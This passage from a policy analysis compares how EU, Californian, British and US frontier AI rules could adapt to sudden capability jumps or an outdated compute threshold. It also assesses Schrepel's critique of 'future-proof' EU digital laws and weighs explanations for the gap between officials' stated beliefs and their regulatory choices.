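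**A sudden jump.** The EU does best among the systems that already have rules, because the AI Office can demand documents, test a model and, in serious cases, have the Commission restrict the model. After the incidents of 2026, the Office asked formal questions within weeks but had not opened a formal case by early December. The Office can also enforce only the existing duties, so if the jump exposed a danger they don't cover, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

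California would probably learn of a jump only indirectly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A jump that took a few weeks could fall between two summaries. An incident report would come sooner, but only after something had gone wrong. The office has no power to stop a model, and the attorney general can act only if a developer has violated SB 53.

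Britain has no frontier AI statute, but it could pass one fastest. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers. This counts against the third premise of the argument for delegation, that legislatures cannot correct rules in time, at least in an emergency that everybody can see. But a law written in a week would probably be a bad one, and Parliament might not see the emergency, since a leap in a model's abilities is much less visible than a pandemic.

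A U.S. president can sign an executive order in a day, but the order has only the force that existing statutes give it, and agencies can be slow to carry it out. After President Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department took almost a year to propose a reporting rule and never finished it.

If compute stopped being a good proxy for capability, the British and American testing bodies would be the least affected, since they can choose any model that seems capable. They have this flexibility because they work without a binding rule, which also means they can't insist on testing a model. The EU's law doesn't depend on compute alone, because the Commission can also designate individual models. But for every small model that turned out to be powerful, the Commission would have to find out about it, collect the evidence and defend its decision.

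The gap between design and stated belief is largest in California. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations isn't a frontier model under SB 53, even if it is as capable as the best models, so its developer would not have to publish a transparency report for it. The Department of Technology could recommend a new definition that included such a model because of its ability. But the department must also favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and a test of ability meets neither requirement well.

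Of the systems in the table, the EU's has powers that fit the widest range of futures, and it is the only one that could change a rule on frontier models without new legislation. Those powers are strongest for steady growth and an ageing proxy, the two scenarios that EU legislators described in Recital 111. They are weakest for a stall, which the recital doesn't describe.

### Schrepel's test of eight EU laws

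Schrepel, the critic of "future-proof" law, reaches a harsher verdict on the EU. He examined all eight of the major digital laws that it adopted between 2022 and 2024, from the Data Governance Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, and assessed each against fourteen criteria in four groups. His article on the full study and a shorter essay, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, give these main findings:

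| Group | Criteria | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duty to collect data; real-time data; machine-readable formats | About 75% of the laws require some data collection; one requires real-time monitoring; two require machine-readable reporting |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; review timetable; whether review is compulsory | Two define concrete indicators; most reviews come every three to five years; six laws use phrases like "where appropriate" |
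| Means of change | Legal procedure; areas open to secondary rules; parts that can change; tightening, loosening or both | Six laws allow any part to change, but only through full legislation |
| Learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; stakeholders' input; impact assessment | Only the Commission can start a revision under any of the eight; the AI Act has the most developed learning bodies |

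He argues that these laws collect information about their effects but don't oblige anyone to act on it, so the EU can "detect but not respond". His proposed remedy includes giving others the power to start a review, for instance a group of member states with at least 35% of the EU's population. He also wants every scheduled review to end with either a proposed change or a reasoned case for leaving the rule as it is.

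The study's strengths are that its sample includes every law in its category and that readers can check each score against the article it rests on. The main limitation is that he scored what the laws provide for, not what officials did with them, so a power the Commission has never used counts the same as one it uses every year. He also had no outcome to compare the scores with, so we can't tell from the study whether laws that meet more of the criteria improve faster.

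SB 53 would probably score higher than most of the eight EU laws on the triggering and learning criteria, because a named body must recommend changes every year, with input from academics, companies and the open-source community, and any legislator can introduce a bill in response. But the law's definition can't change without a new statute.

Three of the claims in the shorter essay about the AI Act are wrong or only partly right.

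The Commission can remove high-risk uses as well as add them, contrary to the claim that it can only add them. Article 7 lets it remove a high-risk system from the list by delegated act if the system no longer poses significant risks and the deletion doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission described this power in its 2026 review. Removal is still harder than addition, which requires the Commission to show that a use is about as risky as those on the list. Meeting both conditions for removal may be difficult unless another law already protects the people affected, so the list may still tend to grow.

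Under Article 112(10), as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals". This contradicts the claim that the word "shall" is missing and that the Commission "may" propose revisions in response to new technology but need not. But the Commission decides what is necessary, so the duty is weak and the claim mostly holds in practice.

The European Commission can use delegated acts to amend the training threshold in Article 51, which is in the body of the Act, so the claim that they can change only the annexes is also incorrect. He is right that the Commission cannot change the definition of an AI system this way.

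He is also right that only the Commission can formally begin a revision. But it doesn't control the outcome. The Commission proposed the Omnibus without a ban on intimate-image generators, and Parliament and the Council added one. They could do so only because a bill was already open.

The record also doesn't fully fit his metaphor of an immune system that detects but can't respond. Detection in the EU is weaker than the metaphor suggests. The Commission's first yearly review was nine months late and used year-old data from news reports, and according to public accounts, companies and outsiders, not regulators, discovered the 2026 incidents. The EU is also more able to respond than he allows. It has delegated powers over the list and the threshold, and since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model. But nothing compels the Commission to decide, which fits his finding about discretionary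 phrases better than his metaphor.

CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, judges the Act by a different standard, technological neutrality, which means that a law should apply in the same way whatever technology a company uses. CERRE also examines how well the Act can adapt when the chain of companies that build and supply AI changes. Neutrality and adaptability don't always go together. A broad definition of an AI system is neutral and needs little updating. A threshold based on training compute isn't neutral, because it favours developers who improve their models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer, so a regulator has to keep adjusting it. A more neutral test, such as one based on what a model can do, would need less adjusting but more judgement in each case.

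Some of the disagreement between Schrepel and the Commission is only about words. He uses "future-proof" for a law meant to keep working without changes, while the Commission used it in May 2026 for a law that regulators can adapt. Both want adaptable law, but they disagree on whether the EU already has it.

### Innocent explanations

Mismatches between words and powers don't have to mean that officials were careless or insincere. There are at least three better explanations.

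Compromise is one good explanation for why the text of these laws doesn't match one leader's speech, since no single person wrote them. Von der Leyen didn't draft the AI Act, and the Californian legislators who removed the attorney general's power to update SB 53's definitions had to agree with colleagues, a governor and, in effect, an industry. The European Parliament rejected the Commission's flexible start date because companies reasonably wanted certainty. But compromise doesn't explain what a single body does afterwards with a power it already has.

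Another explanation is legal limits. The Commission can't add a ban by delegated act, however unpredictable it thinks AI is, because only the legislature can change the list of bans. American courts have made Congress's delegations less secure. But legal limits don't explain every case. The British Parliament faces almost no legal limit on what it can delegate, so the absence of a frontier AI statute there is a political choice. California's legislators delegated authority over the threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed for policy reasons, not because of any legal limit on delegation. A year later, the legislators themselves dropped a similar power from SB 53.

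The most persuasive explanation is that officials hold several beliefs at once. In a statement that the California State Senate published, SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the veto message criticised the bill for not going far enough, "yet goes too far", and treated the risks as urgent while calling for caution. Those positions are in tension but not contradictory, because someone can think that a catastrophe is possible, that nobody knows which models will cause it, and that a badly aimed law would damage an industry that is very important to the state. Newsom began the veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

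CERRE places the proposals to amend the AI Act in a debate about Europe's competitiveness and its poor record of commercialising innovation. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, not because they had a new forecast. In April 2026 Bertuzzi described the threshold as an early test of how adaptable rules can coexist with predictable law. If the Commission believes that AI is unpredictable but that companies need predictable rules, it will reasonably hesitate to change the threshold.

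This explanation accounts quite well for the choice of weak or late mechanisms, but it can't account for everything, because it fits almost any conduct. If a regulator can believe in adaptability whether it changes a rule, leaves it alone or has no rule, then companies and the public can't use the stated belief to predict what it will do. Asking the regulator for its reasons would test the explanation, because a regulator that weighed the arguments and decided to keep a number can explain why.

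At any time since mid-2025, the European Commission could easily have published a few pages explaining why the training threshold of 10^25 was still right, or why it was wrong but not worth changing yet. It didn't need to compromise with Parliament, no treaty prevented it, and a decision to wait would have served the companies that wanted certainty. Article 51 requires the Commission to act "when necessary", but doesn't require it to say when it considers action unnecessary.
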